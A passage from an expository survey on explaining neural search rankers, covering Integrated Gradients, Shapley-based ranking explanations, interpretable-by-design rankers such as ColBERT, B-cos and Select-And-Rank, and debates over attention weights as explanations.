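Another of their axioms, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Otherwise a highlight might reflect arbitrary details of how somebody built the network. However, two networks can reach the same scores by different internal steps, and under this axiom a highlight can't show the difference. Anyone who thinks an explanation should describe those steps, as supporters of the fourth view do, has a reason to reject the axiom.

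The user must also choose a baseline, and the choice can change the highlight. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture. For text, they use all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. No actual text has all-zero embeddings, so the path starts from an input the model could never receive.

They applied the method to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. Most of the highlighted words made sense, such as "how many" for a number. But the network also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, which is the sort of accidental pattern a developer would want to find.

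### Integrated Gradients on search models

Integrated Gradients works well for dense retrievers, the dual encoders that search large collections, because their scores vary smoothly with the embeddings and the number of model runs doesn't grow with the length of the document. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAG-E, a tool built around this idea. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever finds documents and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from them.

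RAG-E highlights the query and the document separately, holding one fixed while it explains the other. Each highlight therefore accounts for the full change in score from its own baseline. If "strike" in the query matches "strike" in the document, both highlights include the match, so adding them together counts it twice.

Randl and colleagues tested four baselines on two retrievers, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2, using 200 queries from MS MARCO with five passages each. They masked each passage's tokens one by one, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and measured the gap between the two curves of falling scores. A good explanation should produce a large gap, and a random one scores about 0. The best baseline replaced every ordinary token with the model's token for an unknown word. It scored 0.50 on DRAGON and 0.73 on Arctic Embed 2, while all-zero embeddings scored 0.45 and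 0.68, and the padding token scored 0.41 and 0.67. The original paper recommended zeros, although Randl and colleagues write that it recommended padding.

With the best baseline and 100 steps, the attributions added up to more than 90% of the score. The plain gradient did far worse on the masking test, scoring 0.21 on DRAGON and −0.18 on Arctic Embed 2. A negative score means that masking the supposedly least important tokens did more damage than masking the supposedly most important ones. LIME scored 0.49 on DRAGON and 0.69 on Arctic Embed 2, and Integrated Gradients clearly beat it only on Arctic Embed 2. A method derived from axioms therefore did at least as well as one built on removal, even though the masking test shares many assumptions with the first view.

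Randl and colleagues interpreted the highlights as a sign that dense retrievers still depend heavily on matching keywords. Nouns and names made up more than 70% of the most highly attributed words for Arctic Embed 2 and about half for DRAGON. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities in Wikidata, 99% of the query words appeared in the top half of document tokens by attribution for DRAGON, which is good evidence of keyword matching. The figure for Arctic Embed 2 was only 30%, which is weak support because the top half of a document's tokens is a generous cutoff.

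RAG-E also computes Shapley values for whole retrieved documents, to measure how much each one affected the generator's answer. When ten documents were retrieved, the one the retriever ranked first was not among the three that most affected the answer for between 16% and 77.5% of queries, depending on the models and the data. A highlight that correctly explains why a document came first may therefore explain little about the answer the user reads.

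*Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (Garouani and Mothe, 2026) uses attributions to improve the search. The system computes Integrated Gradients for each query word against the top five documents and averages the results. It then gives the query and the attributions to a language model, Mistral 7B, with instructions to keep the words with high attributions and clarify those with low ones. For "What is actually in chicken nuggets?", "nuggets" got 0.648, "chicken" 0.217 and every other word less than 0.02. The model rewrote the query as "What are the ingredients in chicken nuggets?" Without the attributions, it only dropped "actually".

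Garouani and Mothe tested the system on three collections with two retrievers, SPLADE and TCT-ColBERT. They scored the top ten results with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. With SPLADE on NFCorpus, a medical collection, NDCG was 0.335 for the original queries, 0.298 after rewriting without attributions and 0.364 after rewriting with them. This 9% gain over the original queries was SPLADE's largest. Its NDCG rose 3% on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and fell 1% on FiQA, a financial collection.

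The largest gain reported for TCT-ColBERT, 10% on SciFact, is probably a mistake. At all five cutoffs, the NDCG figures for the original queries on SciFact are identical to those for another measure, mean average precision, so somebody seems to have copied the wrong column. TCT-ColBERT's gains on the other two collections were 1% and 3%.

The rewriting experiment doesn't show that the attributions were accurate, either. Garouani and Mothe compared real attributions with none, but not with shuffled ones, so the improvement could come partly from a prompt that draws attention to individual words. They did show that low attributions are easy to misread. Keeping only the query words with above-average attributions lowered SPLADE's NDCG on NFCorpus from 0.335 to 0.228. One likely reason is that the attributions divide up the scores of documents already at the top, and a word that adds little to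 those scores can still keep other documents below them.

### Dividing an order instead of a score

Explaining an order with Shapley values requires a value function v that turns the order into a number. Suppose v is 1 when text A ranks strictly above text B and 0 otherwise, and that removing a word removes it from both texts. Without "strike", the texts tie, because each scores 1 with "rail" and 0 without it. With "strike", A ranks higher whichever other words remain. "Strike" therefore gets 1 and "rail" gets 0, although "rail" accounts for 2 of A's 4 points. Dividing A's lead of 3 points instead gives yet another answer.

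| What v measures | Rail | Strike | Ends | Timetable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A's score | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Text A's lead over text B | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Whether A ranks above B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row satisfies all four axioms. The rows differ because they explain different things.

*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) applies this approach to whole lists. The method replaces a feature with the same substitute value in every document, reranks the altered documents, and computes Kendall's tau between the new order and the original. Tau is the value function, and the Shapley formula divides it among the features. The paper also suggests other value functions, such as a version of tau for the top of the list or the change in one document's position.

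The RankingSHAP paper demonstrates the method on an artificial ranker of job candidates. The ranker multiplies the score of most candidates who don't meet the job's minimum requirements by 0.1, so meeting them is usually the most important feature. In a test where every candidate met them, ordinary Shapley values for the individual scores still put this feature first, but RankingSHAP gave it a value near 0 because it could not affect the order. "Rail" gets 0 in the toy example for the same reason.

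RankingSHAP also did best in a larger test on two standard datasets. On one of them, MQ2008, it misplaced the three most important features by an average of 0.1 positions, compared with 1.2 for the better version of Rank-LIME. However, the correct answers in this test were Shapley values of tau, computed with many more samples. The results are therefore evidence that RankingSHAP approximates its own definition well, but not that the definition is right. Both datasets also describe documents by numerical features instead of words, so the results don't directly concern token highlights.

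Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, use words as features and NDCG as the value function. To compute NDCG for a list, one first computes its discounted cumulative gain:

DCG = Σ relⱼ / log₂(j + 1)

where relⱼ is the relevance of the document in position j. NDCG is this sum divided by the largest sum that any order of the same documents could give. If text A has relevance 4 and text B has relevance 1, the order A, B gives 4 + 0.63 = 4.63, which is the maximum, so its NDCG is 1. The order B, A gives 1 + 2.52 = 3.52, so its NDCG is 0.76. When no human labels are available, the ranker's own scores can serve as relevance values.

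For a list of two texts, NDCG and tau produce the same highlight on different scales, since there are only two possible orders. In longer lists, the highlights can differ considerably. Swapping any two neighbours changes tau by the same amount, but swapping the documents in positions 1 and 2 lowers NDCG about 31 times as much as swapping those in positions 9 and 10, if the gap in relevance is the same.

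Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods on 250 queries from each of two collections. Each method could use 5,000 altered copies per decision, and they kept only the seven words with the largest attributions. They then gave each document the sum of the attributions of the words it contained, sorted the documents by this sum, and computed tau between the result and the ranker's order. They call this tau fidelity. For a BERT ranker on MS MARCO with ten documents per query, the results were:

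| Method | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| RankSHAP | 0.59 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.45 |
| Rank-LIME | 0.41 |
| EXS | 0.36 |
| Random attributions | 0.12 |

A tau of 0.59 means that about 36 of the 45 pairs of documents are in the right order, compared with about 33 for RankingSHAP. With 100 documents, RankSHAP's fidelity fell to 0.39. Even for BM25, whose scores are sums over words, RankSHAP reached only 0.63 with ten documents. Seven words with one fixed weight each cannot capture how often a word occurs or how long a document is, so a score of 1 was probably impossible.

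A deeper problem is that the test treats a word's contribution to the order as if it were a contribution to a document's score. Take the texts "rail strike", which scores 5, and "rail strike ends", which scores 4, and let v be 1 when the shorter text ranks strictly above the longer one and 0 otherwise. The texts are identical without "ends" and tie without "strike", so v is 1 only when both words are present, and each word gets a Shapley value of 0.5. The value for "ends" is positive because the word helps to produce the order by lowering the score of the text that contains it. The fidelity test would give the shorter text 0.5 and the longer one 1, which is the wrong order, so an exact Shapley explanation can get the worst possible fidelity. A reader who sees "ends" in green would make the same mistake, and the instructions for Chowdhury and colleagues' user study encouraged this reading.

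### Does RankingSHAP break the axioms?

Chowdhury and colleagues use four axioms, which are Shapley's with monotonicity in place of linearity. RankingSHAP's attributions are by definition the Shapley values of a value function, tau, so they satisfy these axioms for that function, as Heuss and colleagues themselves point out. Chowdhury and colleagues claim instead that RankingSHAP violates all four and that only RankSHAP satisfies them. If that were true, anyone who accepts the second view would have to reject RankingSHAP. KernelSHAP adds some sampling error to both methods.

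The arguments for the charge are mistaken. Chowdhury and colleagues describe RankingSHAP as fitting a surrogate by minimising the square of tau between the surrogate's order and the ranker's. Heuss and colleagues don't do this, and such a procedure would favour a surrogate whose order was unrelated to the ranker's. Chowdhury and colleagues also argue that adding an irrelevant feature could change the number of pairs that tau compares, but these are pairs of documents, and adding a feature doesn't add documents. They also argue that NDCG satisfies the axioms because it is a sum over documents. But the axioms concern a division among words, and Shapley's theorem holds for any value function, not only for sums.

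The peer-reviewed version, *RankingSHAP* (2025), still presents the method as an extension of SHAP, the family of Shapley-based methods that includes KernelSHAP. It adds tests of whether the explanations are correct and complete, again on standard ranking datasets and a simulated ranker.

The remaining disagreement is over which value function to use, and the axioms cannot settle it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argued that the uniqueness theorem is a weak justification for Shapley values because the calculation can be set up in many ways that give very different results. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that explaining a model's yes-or-no decision instead of its probability can change which feature is most important and even the sign of an attribution. Explaining a ranker's order instead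 of its scores is a similar change.

RankSHAP's results suggest that its lead comes from using NDCG as the value function. Chowdhury and colleagues also ran it with other value functions on Robust04, a collection of news articles. For the BERT ranker with ten documents, fidelity was 0.59 with NDCG, 0.56 with DCG, 0.48 with mean average precision and 0.44 with cumulative gain, which adds up relevance without regard to position. RankingSHAP scored 0.43. The figure for cumulative gain is odd. If the documents and their relevance values are fixed, cumulative gain is the same for every order, so all the attributions should be zero. Something other than the order must have changed as words were removed.

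Chowdhury and colleagues propose two conditions for a suitable value function. It should never fall when a document becomes more relevant, or when a more relevant document swaps places with a less relevant one above it. They say many common measures, including NDCG, meet both conditions, and they prefer NDCG partly because search engines already use it widely. DCG meets both conditions, but NDCG fails the first. In the order B, A above, raising A's relevance from 4 to 5 lowers NDCG from 0.76 to 0.74, because the DCG of the best possible order rises by a larger proportion than the DCG of the actual order. This does no harm while the relevance values stay fixed, as they normally do within a single explanation.

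It seems better to choose the value function based on what one wants to explain, as Heuss and colleagues recommend. NDCG suits a search engine whose users rarely look past the first few results. For a job applicant ranked fortieth, the change in their own position would be far more useful, and NDCG may give almost no credit to the words that affect it.

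## Third view: rankers should be built so that their highlights are exact

Choosing a value function or a baseline is a problem only when explaining an existing ranker. Supporters of the third view would rather build a different one. A highlight added afterwards comes from a second procedure, such as a LIME fit, and can misrepresent the ranker even if that procedure runs perfectly. A ranker that computes its score only from the displayed parts needs no second procedure. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. Because an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, she concluded that when the stakes are high, people should use models that need no separate explanation.

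Making the toy ranker's highlights exact would change its rankings very little. One could replace the ranker with LIME's equally weighted formula (−0.25 + 2 for "rail" + 2.5 for "strike" − 0.5 for "ends"), and the highlight would be exact. Across the eight subsets of text A, the formula never reverses the toy ranker's order. It only breaks some ties, for example by putting "rail" above "rail ends".

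Real rankers are harder to replace. Anand and colleagues note that most rankers described as interpretable by design are only partly so. Some combine their parts in a readable way, but the parts are opaque. Others show which text they used but not how.

### Scores that are sums

An additive ranker computes f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ). Each x is one feature of the query and document, such as the BM25 score or the age of the page, and each f is a curve learned from data. Plotting the curves shows what each feature added, so researchers also use additive rankers to test other explanation methods.

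However, the features are often not words. Suppose a document has a BM25 score of 6, with 2 from "rail" and 4 from "strike", and the curve turns this 6 into 3.5 points. If the curve would turn 2 into 2 points and 4 into 3 points, the words' separate values add up to 5 rather than 3.5, so the problem of dividing the score between them returns. A purely additive ranker also can't give a bonus for two features together unless its designer adds a function for that pair.

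ColBERT, which Omar Khattab and Matei Zaharia introduced in 2020, works directly on text. Like a dual encoder, it processes the query and the document separately, but it keeps a vector for every token. For each query token, it finds the document token with the most similar vector, then adds up these best matches:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector of query token i, and dⱼ is the vector of document token j. Suppose the query is "rail strike", the document is "train walkout ends", and the similarities are as follows.

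| Query token | train | walkout | ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| rail | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| strike | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The score is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. A highlight that gives 0.8 to "train" and 0.7 to "walkout" describes this sum exactly, and it can also show which query word each of them matched. But ColBERT computes each vector from the whole text, so the vector for "walkout" depends partly on "ends". Deleting "ends" might raise the match between "strike" and "walkout" from 0.7 to 0.75, even though "ends" has no entry in the sum. Deleting "train" would lower the score by only 0.5 if the other vectors stayed the same, because "rail" would then match "walkout" at 0.3. ColBERT also pads short queries with mask tokens, and their best matches add to the score even though they don't correspond to any word the searcher typed.

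Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, extend the sum all the way back to the input tokens. For any given text, one can write the output of an ordinary network, at least approximately, as

f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

where x is the input, W(x) is a set of weights that depends on the input, and b(x) is a remainder. The first term splits into one number per token, but the remainder belongs to no token. A B-cos model has no remainder, because its designers remove all the constants (called biases) that the network would otherwise add at each layer. The token attributions then add up to the score exactly.

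The design also replaces each ordinary linear step with

ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

where ŵ is a weight vector of length 1 and the cosine measures how closely the input lines up with it. With B at 1.5, an input with a cosine of 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual output, and one with a cosine of 0.1 keeps only 32%. Training therefore favours weights that closely match useful patterns, and irrelevant words tend to get attributions near zero.

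Even an exact sum leaves out how the weight on each word depends on the other words. The toy ranker's score is r + 2s + 2rs − se. Grouping it as r(1 + 2s) + s(2 − e) gives "rail" 3, "strike" 1 and "ends" 0 in text A, while grouping it as r + s(2 + 2r) − es gives 1, 4 and −1. Both sums are exact for every text. A B-cos model's architecture determines the grouping. For example, it counts attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, as part of W(x), although they too depend on the words. B-cos highlights therefore violate implementation invariance, but supporters of the third view can reply that the grouping is at least the one the network uses.

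Wang and colleagues converted BERT into a B-cos model and tested it on three classification tasks. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.0%, which means about 50% more errors. They report a drop of about 1 point on the other two tasks, news topics and hate speech, but elsewhere in the paper the hate-speech figures show a drop of 2.2 points, from 80.8% for ordinary BERT to 78.6% for the B-cos version. On IMDB, the B-cos model reached its best validation result after 4,330 training steps, compared with 6,670 for ordinary BERT. Explaining one review took 0.08 seconds, compared with 6.8 seconds for LIME.

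The B-cos design also seems to have worsened a bias towards flagging posts that contain the word "black" as toxic. In the hate-speech data, people had labelled 49% of the test posts containing the word as toxic. Ordinary BERT flagged 53% of these posts, the B-cos model with B at 1.5 flagged 57%, and the one with B at 2.5 flagged 74%. The highlights can help a developer notice such a bias.

These experiments covered classifiers and text generators, not rankers. The same conversion should work on a BERT cross-encoder, which is also a classifier, but the loss of accuracy could differ. The individual attributions may also be hard to read. In phrases like "not good", the total attribution usually made sense, but the attribution for "good" was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

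### Selecting sentences before ranking

*Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking* (Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand, 2023) proposes Select-And-Rank, whose highlights show exactly which text the ranker scored, but not how much each part added to the score. A selector first gives every sentence in a document a weight for the query and keeps the k sentences with the highest weights, usually 20. A BERT ranker then scores the document using only the query and these sentences, so the rest of the document cannot affect this second step.

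The difficulty is in training the selector. Networks learn by making small changes to their parameters and following the changes that reduce the error. A small change in a sentence's weight usually leaves the top k sentences the same, so the error doesn't change and the selector learns nothing. Leonhardt and colleagues solve this with the Gumbel-max trick, which turns the choice into a random draw. Each sentence i gets a key

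keyᵢ = log wᵢ + gᵢ, with gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

where wᵢ is its weight and uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The sentence with the largest key wins, and it can be shown that each sentence wins with a probability proportional to its weight. Three sentences with weights 6, 3 and 1 win 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

The next step replaces the single winner with shares that change smoothly:

shareᵢ = exp(keyᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(keyⱼ / t)

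The temperature t, a constant, controls how close the largest share is to 1. If the random numbers for the three sentences are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, the keys are 1.32, 2.13 and 0.37. The second sentence has the largest key, so it is selected in this draw, and with t at 1 the shares are 0.27, 0.62 and 0.11. To select k sentences, the procedure lowers each key according to the share its sentence just received, computes new shares, and repeats this until it has made k draws, then adds up each sentence's shares.

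The ranker receives the selected sentences unchanged, but training computes the parameter updates as if each word's vector had been multiplied by its sentence's weight from the draw. This allows the selector to learn from the ranker's errors, so nobody has to label which sentences matter. Training uses pairs of documents and aims to score the more relevant one at least 0.2 higher. After training, the selector keeps the top k sentences without any randomness.

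The selected sentences make some mistakes easy to trace. For the query "how long to hold bow in yoga", one version of the system ranked an irrelevant page fifth, and the page's top sentence was about pulling a hunting bow. In a fact-checking example, the selector kept five sentences from a relevant article on rear admirals but missed the only one that settled the claim, and the article ranked 23rd. The selector caused this error, because the ranker never received the missing sentence.

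Leonhardt and colleagues also added a sentence to every relevant document in the training and test data, so that a model could succeed by looking for that sentence and ignoring the query. The selector gave the planted sentence the highest weight in all but a few cases, so anyone reading the selections would have noticed this shortcut at once. This is stronger evidence than the yoga example because the cause was known in advance.

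The ranker is still an ordinary BERT model. Leonhardt and colleagues acknowledge that it may rely on only some of the selected sentences, and the design doesn't show which. Twenty sentences also roughly fill BERT's 512-token limit. An ordinary BERT ranker that cuts off each document at 512 tokens offers a similar guarantee, since words after the cutoff can't affect its score either. An exact highlight is therefore useful to a reader only if the selection is short or well chosen.

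### What the choice of words can hide

The guarantee covers what the ranker does with the selected text, but not why the selector chose it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) showed how such a highlight can be causally exact and still mislead. The selector is a neural network that processes the whole text, so it can compute the answer and encode it in its choice of words. For example, it might select words near the beginning for one answer and near the end for the other, and the model that receives the selected words could then recover the answer from their positions without using their meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation.

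To see whether the selections carried such information, they trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decisions from the positions of the selected words alone. On IMDB reviews, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the classifier was right 69% of the time for one method that trains the two parts together and 54% for FRESH, which trains them separately. They point out that this doesn't prove the second model used the pattern, because a selector that just looks for opinions could also produce it if opinions tend to appear in different places in positive and negative reviews.

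The selector can also mislead when the second model does use the words it receives. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that mentions Iran and says the writer was "disappointed" that the film was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it predicts a negative answer and passes on only "disappointed". The second model then gives a negative answer because of "disappointed", and the highlight does not show that "Iran" influenced the result.

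The same could happen in a search engine. Suppose a selector has learned to favour one newspaper. It passes on the sentence about the rail strike if the article comes from that newspaper, and a sentence about the weather if it doesn't. The ranker scores the sentence it receives, and the highlight correctly shows that sentence. But a reader would conclude that the favoured article ranked higher because of what it said about the strike, when it did so because of the newspaper's name. This is a serious objection to the third view, because the highlight is exact, as guaranteed, and the reader is still wrong about the cause.

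Lyu (2025), in *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval*, treats the problem as a leak, in which the second model receives information about the answer or the unselected features. Lyu's solution is to reveal features one at a time, choosing each based only on those already revealed, and never to hide one again. The selector therefore cannot base its choice on a word that it then leaves out. Lyu proves that the method has no leaks and considers it applicable to search, although it was developed for machine learning in general.

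A simpler option is to use a selector that cannot learn the task. Leonhardt and colleagues tested this by having BM25 pick the sentences for a ranker trained only on ordinary documents, truncated at the usual length limit, so neither part could have learned a code. BM25 still tends to pick sentences that repeat the query words, but readers can know this in advance.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different remedy, which they call predict-select-verify. The model first makes its decision from the full text. A selector then looks for a highlight that leads the same model to the same decision, and the system checks that it does. Since the decision comes first, the selector can't influence it, and accuracy stays the same. The highlight supports the decision but may not include everything behind it.

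In the toy example, the decision might be that text A ranks above text B. "Strike" and "rail strike" both pass the check, because each still outranks B, so the check doesn't narrow the choice to one highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore look for highlights that explain why the model gave one answer rather than a particular alternative. This fits ranking well, because the text one place lower is an obvious alternative.

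The remedy gives up part of the third view, since the explanation again comes after the score. It also requires the model to handle fragments of text sensibly. If a ranker was trained only on complete passages, its score for the single word "strike" may mean little. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore also trained their model on randomly highlighted texts.

### Training the model on masked text

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. Agreement requires the attributions to predict, within a stated tolerance, how much the output changes when someone masks a token or changes the input in some other specified way. Validity requires the model to have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Under this definition, a masking test can't establish that a highlight is faithful if the model wasn't trained on masked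 text.

Their model, Steerling-8B, meets the second condition for masking because it is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in masked tokens. A mask therefore has a learned meaning, roughly "no information here".

Steerling also uses an exact sum, but of concepts instead of words. Just before the output, the model splits its internal state into contributions from more than 33,000 labelled concepts, about three times as many unlabelled ones, and a remainder. The logit of each possible next token is exactly the sum of these contributions. On average, the concepts account for 88% of the total size of the contributions, but this includes the unlabelled ones, which have no human-readable description. The sum also doesn't show how the input words activated the concepts.

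For token highlights, Madsen and colleagues still use Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the baseline. They write that the path from the baseline to the real token runs through states the model was trained on. This seems overstated, because training covers masks and real tokens but not the blends between them. Integrated Gradients also doesn't always match the effect of removing a word. In the toy example, it gives "strike" 2.5, but removing the word lowers the score by 3. The mask baseline makes Steerling's token highlights better founded than most, but only its concept attributions are exact.

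Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. This difference makes it hard to tell how much the design lowers the score. In smaller experiments that matched computing power, Madsen and colleagues found that adding the concepts shifted the curve of performance against scale by a small, fixed amount, and the penalty did not grow with scale. The concept parts make up about 4% of Steerling's parameters but about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million, so the design suits large models better. It also requires concept labels for the training text, which came to more than a trillion tokens.

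Steerling generates text, and Madsen and colleagues did not test it as a ranker. But if someone used it to judge passages by the logit of "Yes", that score would also divide exactly into concepts.

### The price in ranking quality

The most direct evidence on how exact highlights affect ranking quality comes from Select-And-Rank. Leonhardt and colleagues compared it with other BERT rankers on three collections, using NDCG for the top 20 results. BERT-3S scores every sentence and combines the best three scores with a score for the whole document. Doc-Labeled scores up to 30 passages from each document and combines the results.

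| Ranker | TREC-DL | Core17 | ClueWeb09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select-And-Rank, 20 sentences | 0.597 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| BERT on 20 sentences picked by BM25 | 0.568 | 0.412 | 0.297 |
| BERT on the first 512 tokens | 0.581 | 0.419 | 0.313 |
| BERT-3S | 0.519 | 0.406 | 0.306 |
| Doc-Labeled | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.284 |

Select-And-Rank did best on TREC-DL, although its lead over ordinary BERT was not statistically significant. It was slightly behind the best ranker on ClueWeb09 and further behind on Core17. Letting BM25 pick the sentences, which rules out a learned code, lowered the score by 0.029 on TREC-DL and by almost nothing elsewhere. At this length, then, selecting sentences reduces ranking quality little or not at all compared with other rankers of BERT's size. The comparison doesn't cover the much larger language models that now rank passages.

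When the selector could choose only from the first 20 sentences of each TREC-DL document, keeping 10 of them still gave an NDCG of 0.569, while truncating the input to 256 tokens gave 0.363. Quality fell when the selector kept fewer than about 10 sentences. Long documents are probably redundant enough for a ranker to do without much of the text, but not so redundant that a sentence or two is enough.

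Classifiers that select words first also tend to make more errors. Jacovi and Goldberg collected 25 comparisons between such models, which often selected about a fifth of the text, and similar models that read all of it. Selecting words first increased the number of errors by 0 to 199%, with a median of 20%. Rankers built on readable features can lose quality too, as ExDocS did in a comparison where users found it more interpretable than EXS.

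ColBERT seems to offer the best trade-off for search, since Khattab and Zaharia found it competitive with BERT cross-encoders at a small fraction of the computation, but its highlights are exact only for the final matching step. None of these results shows a ranker matching full-text quality while using only the few words a reader could take in at a glance.

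## Fourth view: the explanation lies in the model's internal steps

Even an exact highlight doesn't show how a ranker used the words. Suppose a second toy ranker adds 2 points for "rail" and 2.5 for "strike" and subtracts half a point for "ends", whatever else the text contains. It gives text A a score of 4, like the original toy ranker, and the Shapley values are 2, 2.5 and −0.5 for both. But only the original gives a bonus for finding the two query words together, and the one-word text "rail" scores 1 with the original and 2 with the second. Another highlighting method might produce different highlights for these two rankers, but it would produce the same highlight for other rankers that score differently, because three numbers can't determine the scores of all eight subsets of text A.

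Supporters of the fourth view think an explanation should describe the steps the ranker takes to turn words into a score, such as finding both query words in a text and adding a bonus to its score. Someone who knows these steps can predict how the ranker will treat texts it hasn't been tested on.

### Attention weights as highlights

Attention weights were the first internal signal that researchers used as a highlight. In each layer of a model like BERT, every token gets a new vector, built partly from a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights in this average are the attention weights. The weight that token i puts on token j is

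exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ), with sᵢⱼ = (uᵢ · vⱼ) / √d

where uᵢ and vⱼ are vectors that the layer computes from the two tokens, and d is the number of dimensions in each. If s is 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to 1. Each layer computes several sets of weights in parallel, using units called attention heads. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a developer who wants one colour per word has to combine a great many weights. And because no weight can be negative, the colours could not show that "ends" counts against text A.

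Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested simpler models, mostly classifiers, with a single layer of attention on top of a recurrent network, which passes information along the text from word to word. They first compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effects of removing single words. On film reviews, Kendall's tau was about 0.37 for gradients and 0.3 for removal. On sorting baseball posts from hockey posts, tau was between 0.05 and 0.14.

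Jain and Wallace then looked for different weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model put a lot of weight on "waste". They found another set that favoured "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible, so a highlight of either one is misleading.

The recurrent network is probably a large part of the problem. It passes information between words, so the vector at "was" can contain information from "waste", and the attention weight at "was" then no longer applies to that word alone. When Jain and Wallace used a network that processed each word separately, tau between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 on film reviews. Attention highlights of cross-encoders are likely to have the same problem, because BERT mixes information between tokens in every layer.

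Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, bypassing the trained part of the model that computes them. Film reviews averaged 179 tokens, and the new weights had to preserve only one output, so it is unsurprising that Jain and Wallace found some that did. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

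"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether the weights carry information by training a simple model that processes each word without its context and combines the results using fixed weights. On film reviews, weights from the original attention model gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.905, and equal weights gave 0.863. Weights from a rival model, trained to make similar predictions with different attention, gave only 0.700. On hospital records of patients with anaemia, however, the rival's weights did as well as the original ones (0.932 against 0.931). The test also measures whether the weights are useful for the task, and weights can be useful without reflecting how the original model used the words.

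Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took a middle position. They changed the attention weights in trained classifiers and found that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of inputs but is not a fail-safe indicator.

The evidence from rankers is worse for attention. Qiao and colleagues found that common words such as "the" got as much attention from a BERT ranker as other words did, although removing them had no effect on ranking quality. The most attention went to the special tokens that mark the start of the input and separate the query from the passage. *An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking* (Zhan, Mao and colleagues, 2020) compared attention with Integrated Gradients on the smaller BERT ranker that Nogueira and Cho had released. Anand and colleagues report that the two were negatively correlated in this comparison, so tokens with more attention tended to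 get less credit for the score. Much of the attention went to the special tokens and to full stops.

A likely reason is that a head's weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is useful to it. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that separators received over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10, but that changing this attention had very little effect on the output. The paper suggests that attending to a separator is how a head does nothing. A highlight made from raw attention could therefore mark the full stops in a passage more strongly than the important words.

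### Tracing a cross-encoder

Attention can still be useful as a clue if researchers check it against other evidence. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, did this for three cross-encoders. MonoBERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters, and MonoBERT-base has 12 layers. MiniLM also has 12 layers but only 33 million parameters, and it learned partly by imitating the attention patterns of another model. The data were 226 queries from the TREC Deep Learning tracks, which use MS MARCO passages, and six collections from other domains, including finance and medicine. The study combined four methods:

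- Neuron Integrated Gradients extends Integrated Gradients to units inside the network. Here it measured how much each unit helped the model to prefer a relevant passage to an irrelevant one.
- An information bottleneck learns which transfers of information between tokens it can shut off while preserving the model's predictions.
- Ablation sets chosen attention weights to zero and measures how much worse the ranking becomes.
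- A comparison of attention patterns shows which heads behave differently on relevant and irrelevant passages.

In the early and middle layers, tokens exchange information within the query, within the passage and between the two. Some attention heads connect a query token to the same token in the passage. To find such heads, Vast and colleagues recorded the largest attention weight that each query token put on any passage token, and compared relevant passages with random ones. In MiniLM, one head in the fifth layer and one in the eighth stood out. Their attention was concentrated on fewer tokens in relevant passages than in random ones, and fell more often on tokens identical to the query token.

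Other heads concentrated in the same way on tokens that were not identical, which suggests that they match words by meaning, such as "strike" and "walkout". These heads tend to be in later layers than the heads for exact matches. This order makes sense because a token's vector contains little information about its meaning in context until earlier layers have added it from the surrounding words.

In the later layers, information moves mostly into the query tokens. Most of it reaches the output token, a special token at the start of the input, only in the last few layers. The model computes the score from this token. Blocking all transfers into the output token did little harm, especially in MiniLM and MonoBERT-base, until the block extended to those last layers. MiniLM seems to do most of the processing in the query and passage tokens, while MonoBERT-large moves less processed information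 to the output token and refines it there over several layers.

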